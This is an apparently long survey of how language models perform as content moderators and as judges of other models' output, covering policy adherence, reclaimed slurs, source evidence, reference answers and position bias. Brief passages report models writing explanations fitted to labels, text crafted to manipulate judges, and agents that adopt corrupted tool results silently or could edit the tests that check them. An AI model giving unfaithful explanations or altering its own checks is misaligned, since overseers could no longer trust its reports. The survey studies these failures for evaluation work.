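Newer models of this kind are much smaller. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters. Its developers had a language model rewrite harmless sentences into harmful ones, then paired each harmful sentence with two questions, one about the harm it contained and one about a similar harm it did not. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model built on a 4-billion-parameter base that accepts a custom policy in free text. The model can give a quick verdict or first write out how the policy applies, so that an auditor can read the reasoning.

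### Whether the model follows the text

*LPG* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether three small models follow a written policy by deleting the rule that a post breaks and checking whether the verdict changed. The verdict became "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, in 82% when the same model reasoned first, and in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised in this kind of screening. With no policy at all, the models labelled nearly every post safe. DynaGuard thus rarely flagged posts without a policy, but when it had one, its flags often had little to do with which rules the policy contained. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, also cut its accuracy from about 82% to 74%, while Qwen's accuracy with reasoning stayed about the same.

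Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested larger models by giving them the same text with different criteria (*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, 2026). The appearance criterion covers offensive wording, the intention criterion covers a harmful attitude in the writer, and the demonstration criterion covers usable detail about how to do harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 marked it unsafe under both.

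The texts came from four existing datasets, none of which had separate labels for the three criteria. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as harmful theme and approval of the act, and turned the scores into labels using fixed cut-offs. For instance, a text violates the demonstration criterion if it scores above 3 for harmful theme and above 4 for either procedural steps or vivid detail.

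The table covers only texts that violate exactly one of two criteria, intention and demonstration. It gives the share of these texts on which each model judged both criteria correctly.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
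| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would score 0.25. Every model scored lower on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, because models often gave the same verdict under both criteria, so one had to be wrong. The same models were 90–94% accurate on ToxicChat's original labels, which mix several kinds of harm.

The labels are the obvious weak point because they rest on another model's scores. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the derived labels in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Label errors at that rate could explain some of the failures on ToxicChat, but hardly most. None of the four models is current, but *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and five configurable moderation models and found them still far from reliable when rules depended on each other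 or a policy defined a new concept. Checking each rule separately helped.

On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts that violated the appearance criterion but only 33% of those that violated the intention criterion. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language because of the words in it, much as the models in Gligoric's tests confused quoting hate speech with endorsing it.

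A model's explanation does not prove which criteria it used. When Meta's engineers rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The engineers also found that models in training increasingly wrote explanations to fit the correct label. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

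### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of the same ability, because the offensive word appears whether the post is hateful or affectionate. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, with the older Perspective API for comparison. The audit used 100 posts for each of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

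Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all posts, and nearly every score for the n-word was below zero. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

In some cases the verdict clearly departed from the written rule. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits hate that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which on a plain reading does not cover members of a group using a reclaimed slur with pride. Yet the model flagged such uses of two of the slurs at high rates, usually as hate.

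The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not use the definitions. Among the models that explained their verdicts, explanations changed more consistently than decisions. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*.

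ShieldGemma improved most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang read this as the model becoming more lenient in general. The larger fall for reclaimed uses may mean that the statement helped the model distinguish the two uses a little, but adding it would also let more real abuse through.

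The audit is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the community, but WildGuard had no access to that information, so part of the disagreement comes from missing context. WildGuard's developers also designed it for requests to chatbots, not for standalone posts. Even so, a platform that ran it on social media posts would silence the people its hate speech rule is supposed to protect.

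### Instructions, examples and precedents

A platform can also show a model examples of its past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compared instructions with examples on ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. A quarter are random posts, a quarter are posts that Bluesky had moderated, a quarter are unmoderated posts that closely resemble the moderated ones, and the rest come from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

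In one setup, the models received short definitions of each label, the reasons behind the policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. In the other, they received the definitions, ten past decisions per label, and ten safe posts. The table gives results on the random posts when the most typical past cases served as examples.

| Reviewer | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
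| Gemini 3.5, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4, full policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, full policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral, full policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

For the best model, instructions and examples worked equally well. The 0.01 difference between them isn't meaningful, because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules. But with examples, Gemma 4 processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly, and GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much to run.

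Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, as Majumdar and colleagues stress, but nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong, while Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none of these posts. A platform that removes posts automatically might reasonably prefer Bluesky's system despite its lower F1. Gemini is far better for finding posts that people will then review.

Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought it closer to the human rate. But when the researchers asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules behind their verdicts on the moderated posts, 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not apply to any of the posts, and a model may use a rule without citing it.

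The two specialised safety models did poorly. Llama Guard 4 improved when it received Bluesky's policy but remained well behind Llama 4, the general model its developers built it from. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts. Its developers report an F1 of 91.3% on their own test of adaptability, but each query in that test was one short question about one category, which is very different from a 3,000-word policy with exceptions. Violations are also rare among random posts, which lowers precision for any model.

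*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) separated the effect of written rules from that of past decisions. It tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. In the main comparison, both models were given the complete list of rules, with or without the five most similar earlier cases, and had to identify the exact rule broken or indicate that none was.

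Adding the earlier cases to the written rules raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1% in six large Reddit communities, from 48.4% to 53.6% across a wider set of communities, and from 29.4% to 51.6% on Facebook's 41 hate speech rules. Half of the comments in the wider Reddit set broke no rule, so Jev with the written rules alone was slightly less accurate than approving every comment would have been. Laya gained little or nothing from the earlier cases on Reddit. With only the written Facebook rules, Laya flagged every violating sentence but named the right rule for about one in ten.

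Another result from the Facebook test suggests that the written rules had little influence on Jev's decisions. When Jev chose only among the rules found in the similar cases, it was right 50.9% of the time without the rules' descriptions and 50.8% with them. Jev seems to have relied on the resemblance to earlier cases. Doing so is sensible if those cases were decided correctly, but annotators on ModerationBench found no violation in about 16% of the posts Bluesky had moderated.

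*Case as Judge* (2026) takes reliance on precedent further, with a system that retrieves similar past cases and decides by a vote of their labels. Staff change the policy by editing the library of cases, without retraining the model or rewriting a prompt. Anyone who wants to know the policy then has to study the cases.

### How criteria lose their independence

A model can follow its criteria faithfully and still give a verdict of little value if the criteria came from the system or company under review. Reflection wrote the policy for Iris Content Guard, used a jury of language models to label about 60,000 training records under that policy, and built the main test. The jury matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Different models labelled the test responses, which reduces the risk that the training and test labels share one model's mistakes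 but does not correct mistakes in the policy.

Other organisations had built the public benchmarks around different policies, so the benchmarks could not serve as an outside check as they stood. Ovalle and colleagues therefore had two models look for labels that conflicted with Reflection's policy, and removed about 16% of the items. The benchmarks had labelled nearly nine in ten of the removed items harmful. Before the filtering, Iris and Shieldstral were about level on requests, with average F1 scores of 81.6% and 81.9%. Afterwards, Iris scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 87.4%.

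Filtering is defensible, since a classifier should not lose points for ignoring rules it was not asked to apply. The two models that did the filtering were also competitors of Iris, and the researchers published scores with and without filtering. A platform that considers the removed items harmful should use the unfiltered scores.

A company can also supply both the criteria and the model that reads them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. These policies save small developers a lot of work, but a developer who adopts them unchanged relies on OpenAI for both the view of what is harmful to teenagers and the model that applies it.

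Models can also write criteria. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a short human description of a subject, searches the web and turns what it finds into moderation rules. Two small models then applied the rules to an OpenAI benchmark covering five subjects. The drafted policies worked better than bare definitions or sets of examples, and in several subjects they did about as well as sections written by experts. This is good evidence that a model can produce a usable first draft, but weaker evidence that the draft is complete, because a test against existing labels cannot reveal a harm that the labels also miss.

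If a judge model writes a grading rubric after reading a chatbot's answer, it can copy the answer's mistakes into the rubric, even if it has no preference for its own answers. In the bookstore problem, the rubric might list $295 as the correct total, and the judge would then mark the right answer, $280, wrong. GPT-4 made fewer errors in maths when it solved the problem before seeing the answers, and writing a rubric from the question alone should help for the same reason. It will not help if the judge and the chatbot share a misconception.

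Finally, people revise criteria after seeing what a model does with them. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this deliberately when preparing CoPE's training data. They drafted a policy, had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning, and ran the same posts through a GPT-4-powered moderation tool under both wordings. They then reviewed the posts that received different labels and rewrote the policy so the tool could interpret it more accurately, repeating the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

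The method finds ambiguous wording quickly. But if GPT-4 misread both versions in the same way, the labels matched and nobody looked at the post in that round. The error could then pass into the training data and the test set, which came from the same process. This may partly explain why CoPE beat GPT-4o on the developers' hate speech test but only tied on Ethos. Human policy teams also learn from cases and rewrite their rules, which is fine if people who took no part in the rewriting then label new posts for the test.

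### When written criteria can be inspected and changed

The main argument for putting the policy in the prompt is that people can read it, object to it and change it the same day. OpenAI does this with its internal tool. It often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. Chance and Chang support part of the argument. The systems they could not steer were also the ones whose criteria were hardest to see, so a platform that discovered these systems' bias against reclaimed language could not correct it by rewriting a rule.

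Outsiders can understand a model's decisions from the published policy only if that policy is the one in the prompt. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use the rules of Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. If a model were given internal guidance like the guidance that caused Meta's error on the Brazilian bus video, it would repeat the error, and a reader of the public rules could not tell why.

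When the written criteria change, the model's verdicts must also change, but only in the intended cases. The extra sentence about reclaimed language made ShieldGemma more lenient towards real abuse as well, which a platform would discover only by testing the new wording on labelled posts containing reclaimed language and posts containing real abuse. A platform can test an existing rule by deleting it and running the same posts again. If the model still flags most of the posts that only that rule prohibited, rewriting the rule will probably not change much either.

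## What evidence the model reviewer is shown

Researchers can test whether a model uses a rule by deleting that rule from the prompt. To test evidence in the same way, they add or remove the material that the item under review should agree with, keep the model, criteria and item fixed, and see how the verdict changes. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran this test on seven public datasets and found that the evidence mattered more than the choice of judge.

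### An error that the answer does not reveal

One of the datasets, RAGTruth, consists of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the errors. In one case, the user asked how much it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. The assistant found three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, with a possible maximum of $400 to $500. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only this reply, three times, and each time it found no error. The reply is fluent and cautious, and declining to guess would have been right if the information had been missing. The same judge flagged the reply when its prompt included the passages.

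A more capable judge would face the same problem. Imagine that the same reply turns up in two cases. In the first, the passages contain no prices and the reply is correct. In the second, they contain a price range and the reply is wrong. A judge that reads only the reply has identical input both times, so it flags the reply with the same probability, q, in both cases. Its sensitivity is q and its specificity is 1 − q. The average of the two, known as balanced accuracy, is

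(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5,

which is also what a coin toss would score. A better model might choose a different q, but the result stays at 0.5.

A judge can sometimes use its own knowledge to make up for a missing source. For example, it can reject a wrong date for a famous battle without looking anything up. But it can't tell from its own knowledge what three particular web pages about building costs contained.

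### Scores with and without the source

In the main experiments, a "blind" judge read the output and a list of error types, and in some tests it also read the user's question. An "informed" judge was the same model given the same prompt plus the source. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest. The table gives balanced accuracy for all three judges in the first row and for Gemini alone in the other rows.

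| Material under review | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about documents | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| Sentences in news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to factual questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in dialogues | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

In the first row, the worst judge with the document did far better than the best judge without it. The test used 1,100 claims from 11 collections, and the document helped in every collection.

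Judges that aren't shown the source miss errors and also flag correct sentences as wrong. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors in the news summaries, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article in its prompt, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the incorrect ones than before.

Checking the output for internal contradictions did not solve the problem, because an answer can contradict its source and still be consistent with itself. When the researchers gave the blind judge a tool for this check, the share of marked errors it found on RAGTruth fell from 65% to 30%, though it also produced fewer false positives.

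The last two rows of the table show that a source sometimes helps little. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use very long sources. In two tests on translations out of English, adding the original text even reduced the share of errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

The study has several weaknesses. Its authors work at a company, Hosho, and they tested only three judges, two of them mid-range models. They recorded 83 predictions beforehand in a private repository, so outsiders could not verify the dates. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from cybernetics, the theory of control systems, failed.

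Some results also depend on a small language model that decided whether a judge's complaint matched a marked error. With a stricter matching method, the blind judge found 95% of the errors on RAGTruth and the informed judge 92%, so the informed judge's advantage disappeared. The first row of the table is the paper's best evidence that the source matters, because the judge only had to say whether each claim was supported, which requires no matching.

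### How much of the source a judge needs

Long sources cost money to process, so developers want to know how much they can leave out. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 RAGTruth answers by showing the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, and false accusations rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. These losses are small given how much text was left out, but the test failed by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

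When the judge received everything except those closest sentences, its false accusations nearly tripled. In a separate test, it made 20.9 false accusations per error-free answer when given a source for a different question, compared with 12.4 when given no source. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering sensitivity by 2 to 5 points. A developer who is unsure which passage matters is therefore safer including too many passages than risking leaving out the right one.

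Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88, and the judge still found almost as many errors. Citations also let a person check a complaint quickly. On long documents, asking the judge to restate the source before deciding lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

### Reference answers and sources

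Many tests come with a reference answer, a sample of a good response, which developers may be tempted to give the judge instead of the source. On the news summaries, a human-written reference summary didn't help the judge by itself. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference alone and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article. When the judge had the article, adding the reference made it perform worse. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%.

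The likely reason is that a summary leaves out most of an article. Suppose an article reports that a fire destroyed a school and that nobody was hurt, and the reference summary mentions only the fire. A second summary that adds that nobody was hurt is just as faithful to the article, but a judge comparing it with the reference finds no support for the addition. Comparing two short texts may also be easier for a model than searching a long article. That would explain why the model relied on the reference when it had both the reference and the article, though Kumar and colleagues did not test this directly.

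On questions with one correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was higher with the reference answer (0.919) than with the background text (0.852). Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference, 88% compared with 85%.

The news result comes from one dataset and one judge, and it is not a reason for developers to avoid references for open-ended work in general. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 judges on five datasets of such tasks. Their average accuracy was 72.3% without a reference and 79.1% with the best prompt that included one. Two other prompts with references reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, so the judge needs good instructions on how to use the reference. The two papers are compatible because a strong sample answer can show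 a judge what a good response looks like without containing every fact in the source. A judge checking whether a summary is faithful to an article should have the article and no reference.

### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

Without a source or a reference answer, a judge model has to rely on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and experts graded 1,200 model answers to these and to some maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. The experts also graded the judge models' own answers, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could solve.

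The table gives agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when the judge had to pick the correct one of two answers.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
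| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Phi 4 graded no better than chance on questions it could not answer. An expert's solution restored most of the lost performance for all three judges, and even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with one than GPT-4o could without one.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) explains that a judge that is confident in a wrong answer uses it as the answer key and so marks correct answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar even when the judge had not written an answer beforehand. Their blind judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it read only the answer, and 54% when it also read the question. Seeing the question probably led the model to form its own idea of the answer, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

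Judges can also be too lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports this from experiments in three languages.

References also need checking. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference solutions that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions. Reference-guided grading greatly reduced GPT-4's errors in the original MT-Bench study, but on harder questions it can introduce new ones. When the researchers deliberately gave judges subtly wrong solutions, agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, from 0.46 without a reference. Agreement was 0.61 when GPT-4o wrote the solutions and people verified them, not far below the 0.69 for solutions written by people. A team can save work by having experts check model-written references instead of writing their own.

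All of these judges date from 2024, and current models could answer many of the questions they got wrong. But the difficulty recurs whenever developers test a new model on problems at the limit of what any model can do, because the judge is likely to struggle with them too.

### Evidence that the judge ignores

A correct reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. In one example, they changed the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A judge following the instructions should then accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Buffon".

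GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was randomly swapped for another. GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%, and its losses on the other datasets were similar or smaller. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own knowledge, so the judges could do the task but relied on that knowledge instead of the reference. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

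A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference and still grade the answer correctly. Overruling is risky when facts have changed since the judge was trained. If a company changes its refund period from 30 days to 14, the reference will be the current policy, and a judge that relies on its training data instead will mark the correct answer wrong. GPT-5's results suggest that newer models are much less prone to this, but a developer can test a judge with little effort by swapping a few references and checking whether the verdicts change.

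### When a system acts on a blind judge's reports

In the cases described so far, a wrong verdict only made a score inaccurate. In many current systems, a model also revises its work in response to a judge's complaints, so the judge's errors end up in the work too.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a format. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses that met 84% of 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed each response, the original model revised it, and the program checked it again. Revisions based on a blind judge's reports lowered the share of requirements met to 70%. Telling the models to revise without a report raised it to 87%.

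The models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when they revised using the blind judge's reports, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken when they were told only to revise. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as violations, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell with every round, from 85% at the start to 73%, 71% and 68%.

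The blind judge in this experiment had not seen the instruction at all, so it could only guess at the requirements it complained about. Few developers would set up a judge that way, but many give it the user's request and leave out a separate system prompt containing further rules. Another version of the experiment imitated this by removing the requirements on format, length and wording from the request shown to the judge. Revisions based on this judge's reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, whereas an instruction to revise, with no report, raised it by about 6.

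They also repeated the loop on factual questions and arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of requirements met, or of answers that were correct, after one round.

| | Instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| "Revise", with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
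| Report from a perfect checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The factual questions are the most realistic case, because the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the source. There was still a loss, but it was about the same as when the model was told to revise for no reason. In arithmetic, that instruction did the most harm, probably because a model that has already solved a problem correctly has nothing new to check and changes its answer anyway.

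Gemini's informed reports barely helped on any of the three tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed reports raised scores by about 7, 16 and 6 points, while blind reports again lowered them. A developer can therefore expect a judge that lacks the relevant material to make results worse, but giving it the material doesn't guarantee an improvement. A small trial that includes a "revise" instruction with no report would show whether the judge's complaints are worth acting on.

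### Evidence supplied by the system under review

A judge with plenty of evidence may still depend on the system it is reviewing, because that system chose or wrote the evidence. This happens whenever a judge checks a chatbot's answer against the passages the chatbot retrieved. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy chatbot for students. People and GPT-5.4 both graded the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 saw the same passages as the chatbot. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.67 for whether the answers followed from the passages, and people gave 1.63. It gave 1.44 for whether the answers were correct, and people gave 1.24.

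The paper attributes the second gap to lenient LLM judges, but the passages could also have contributed. If the chatbot retrieves last year's deadline and repeats it accurately, the answer follows from the passage but is wrong, and a judge shown only that passage can't tell. Agreement was much weaker on individual answers than on the averages, with a kappa of 0.40 for faithfulness to the passages and 0.14 for correctness.

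A judge can check a summary for contradictions, but it needs the original to find out what the summary leaves out. Meta's automated risk reviews have the same limitation because they rely on questionnaires filled in by product teams. A citation is easier to verify if the judge can open the cited document and see whether it supports the claim. Even then, a later document that the answer doesn't mention may have superseded the cited one.

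A judge shown an explanation can check whether each step follows from the last, but it can't tell from the text whether those steps led to the output. Meta's engineers found models writing explanations to fit a label. Logs record more of what happened, but You and colleagues point out that they may omit decisive facts about files, databases or what was on the screen. If an agent's log records that it saved a report, the judge still has to open the file to check that it isn't empty.

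*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) measured how gaps in a record of replaced documents affect judges. The study used internet technical standards, whose publisher lists which document replaced which. The judge saw an answer citing a standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited document and a newer one, and had to report whether the cited standard had been replaced by a given date. In some runs it also saw one line from a replacement record, from which the researchers had deleted half of the 48 replacements.

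For the 24 deleted replacements, the record listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors from the documents alone, but only 1 when it saw the record alongside the same documents. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. The judges raised no complaint about most of the answers they missed.

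Changing the line to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not prevent the drop in errors caught. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the three larger models, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. The warning also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every error, but a simple lookup would have done the same without a language model.

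The experiment covers one collection of documents, and the people running the check supplied the record. A record supplied by the system under review could do more harm, because it is likely to have gaps in the same places where the system made mistakes. For example, an agent that overlooked an amendment will leave it out of both its answer and its list of amendments.

A judge may read things that aren't evidence about the item, such as an earlier score, another model's advice or a label naming the author. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges shifted their scores towards earlier ones even after being told to disregard them. The text under review can also be written to sway the judge. *SoK* (2026), a survey on grading legal answers, concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to manipulation.

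### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge can depend less on supplied material by gathering evidence itself before it decides. You et al. call this approach "Agent-as-a-Judge". The judge chooses a check, such as opening a file, running a program or searching for a document, and adds the result to its notes. It repeats this until it has enough evidence for a verdict. Some systems follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result.

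Tools can give a judge two kinds of evidence it would otherwise lack. It can inspect the actual state of a computer system by rerunning code or querying a database, instead of trusting the agent's account. It can also look up information from outside the case, for example to check whether the dose in a medical report matches the current prescribing information, instead of relying on its own memory.

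*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a simple way to give a judge evidence on factual questions. A language model turns the question into up to three Wikipedia searches, and a second step condenses the results into a short note with sources. The judge first checks whether an answer matches a list of reference answers, and consults the note if it does not. The search does not use the answer under review, so the answer cannot influence which evidence the judge sees.

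The method was tested on 998 new answers, 400 of which people labelled by looking up the facts. An estimated 30% of the answers that the dataset's original labels marked wrong were in fact correct, mainly because the reference lists were incomplete or out of date. Averaged over correct and incorrect answers, the new method's error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. The improvement came from accepting correct answers missing from the reference lists. The new method was also more lenient than that grader towards wrong answers, with an error of 0.073 against 0.027, so a developer mainly concerned about false approvals might still prefer the other grader.

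You et al. compared five more elaborate judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. The benchmarks mostly test which answer people prefer, and looking things up helps little with questions of taste. This makes them a poor test of how well these judges find missing evidence, and You et al. call for benchmarks designed to measure that.

A moderation model with tools could read the thread around a post to find out whether its author is quoting an insult in order to object to it. This would supply the context that was missing in several failures in moderation tests, though the model would still have to apply the policy correctly.

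Search results and program output can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which AI agents adopted corrupted results more than a third of the time with every tool tested, and rarely warned the user of the conflict. Evidence from a tool can also depend on the system under review. If an agent can edit the files and test scripts that the judge inspects, those may contain the agent's mistakes too. Running the agent's code against tests that someone else wrote avoids this problem.

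## How the form of a comparison changes the verdict

Even when a judge has complete and independent evidence, every verdict format allows factors other than quality to influence the result. In a pairwise comparison, the verdict also depends on what the other answer is and which answer comes first. A judge that scores one answer at a time must decide for itself what separates a 6 from a 7, and another judge may decide differently. A rubric leaves the judge less freedom by replacing the overall score with separate marks, but the order of the rubric items can affect those marks.

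*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve biases in AI judges. It tests for them by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers or the tone of one, and counting how often the judge keeps its verdict. When the two answers swapped places, ChatGPT kept its verdict in 57% of cases, and Claude 3.5, the most consistent of six models, in 83%.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated nine of the twelve tests in October 2026. To correct for judges that change their verdict when given the same prompt again, they subtracted the share of verdicts each judge kept after the swap from the share it kept when the prompt was repeated unchanged. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude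 Sonnet 5.5.

### Position

Position still has a large effect in some tests. *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports 8,000 blind comparisons of dictionary definitions by four language models. Some definitions came from five established English dictionaries and some from the same four models. The first definition won 65.7% of the time. Fair judges would have chosen it about half the time if every definition was equally likely to come first. Judges would produce the observed result if they picked the first definition regardless of content in 31% of comparisons and judged the rest fairly, since 0.31 + 0.69/2 is about 0.66.

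The effect of answer order depends partly on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's win rate is from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. Among 21 judges, the distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Which position is favored also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of them it chose whichever summary appeared second.

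Position also seems to matter more when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models write summaries of the same length for 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four judges, most of them small or older models, then picked the better of two summaries. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article opened the prompt and the second when the article came last.

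Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell the summaries apart. This is plausible but unproven, because the pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the others.

### What to do when the order changes the verdict

The standard test for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 100 questions. The new model wins in both orders on 40 questions and the old one on 30. On the other 30, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

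| Treatment of the 30 contradictory questions | New model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Use only the order with the new model first | 70% |
| Use only the order with the old model first | 40% |
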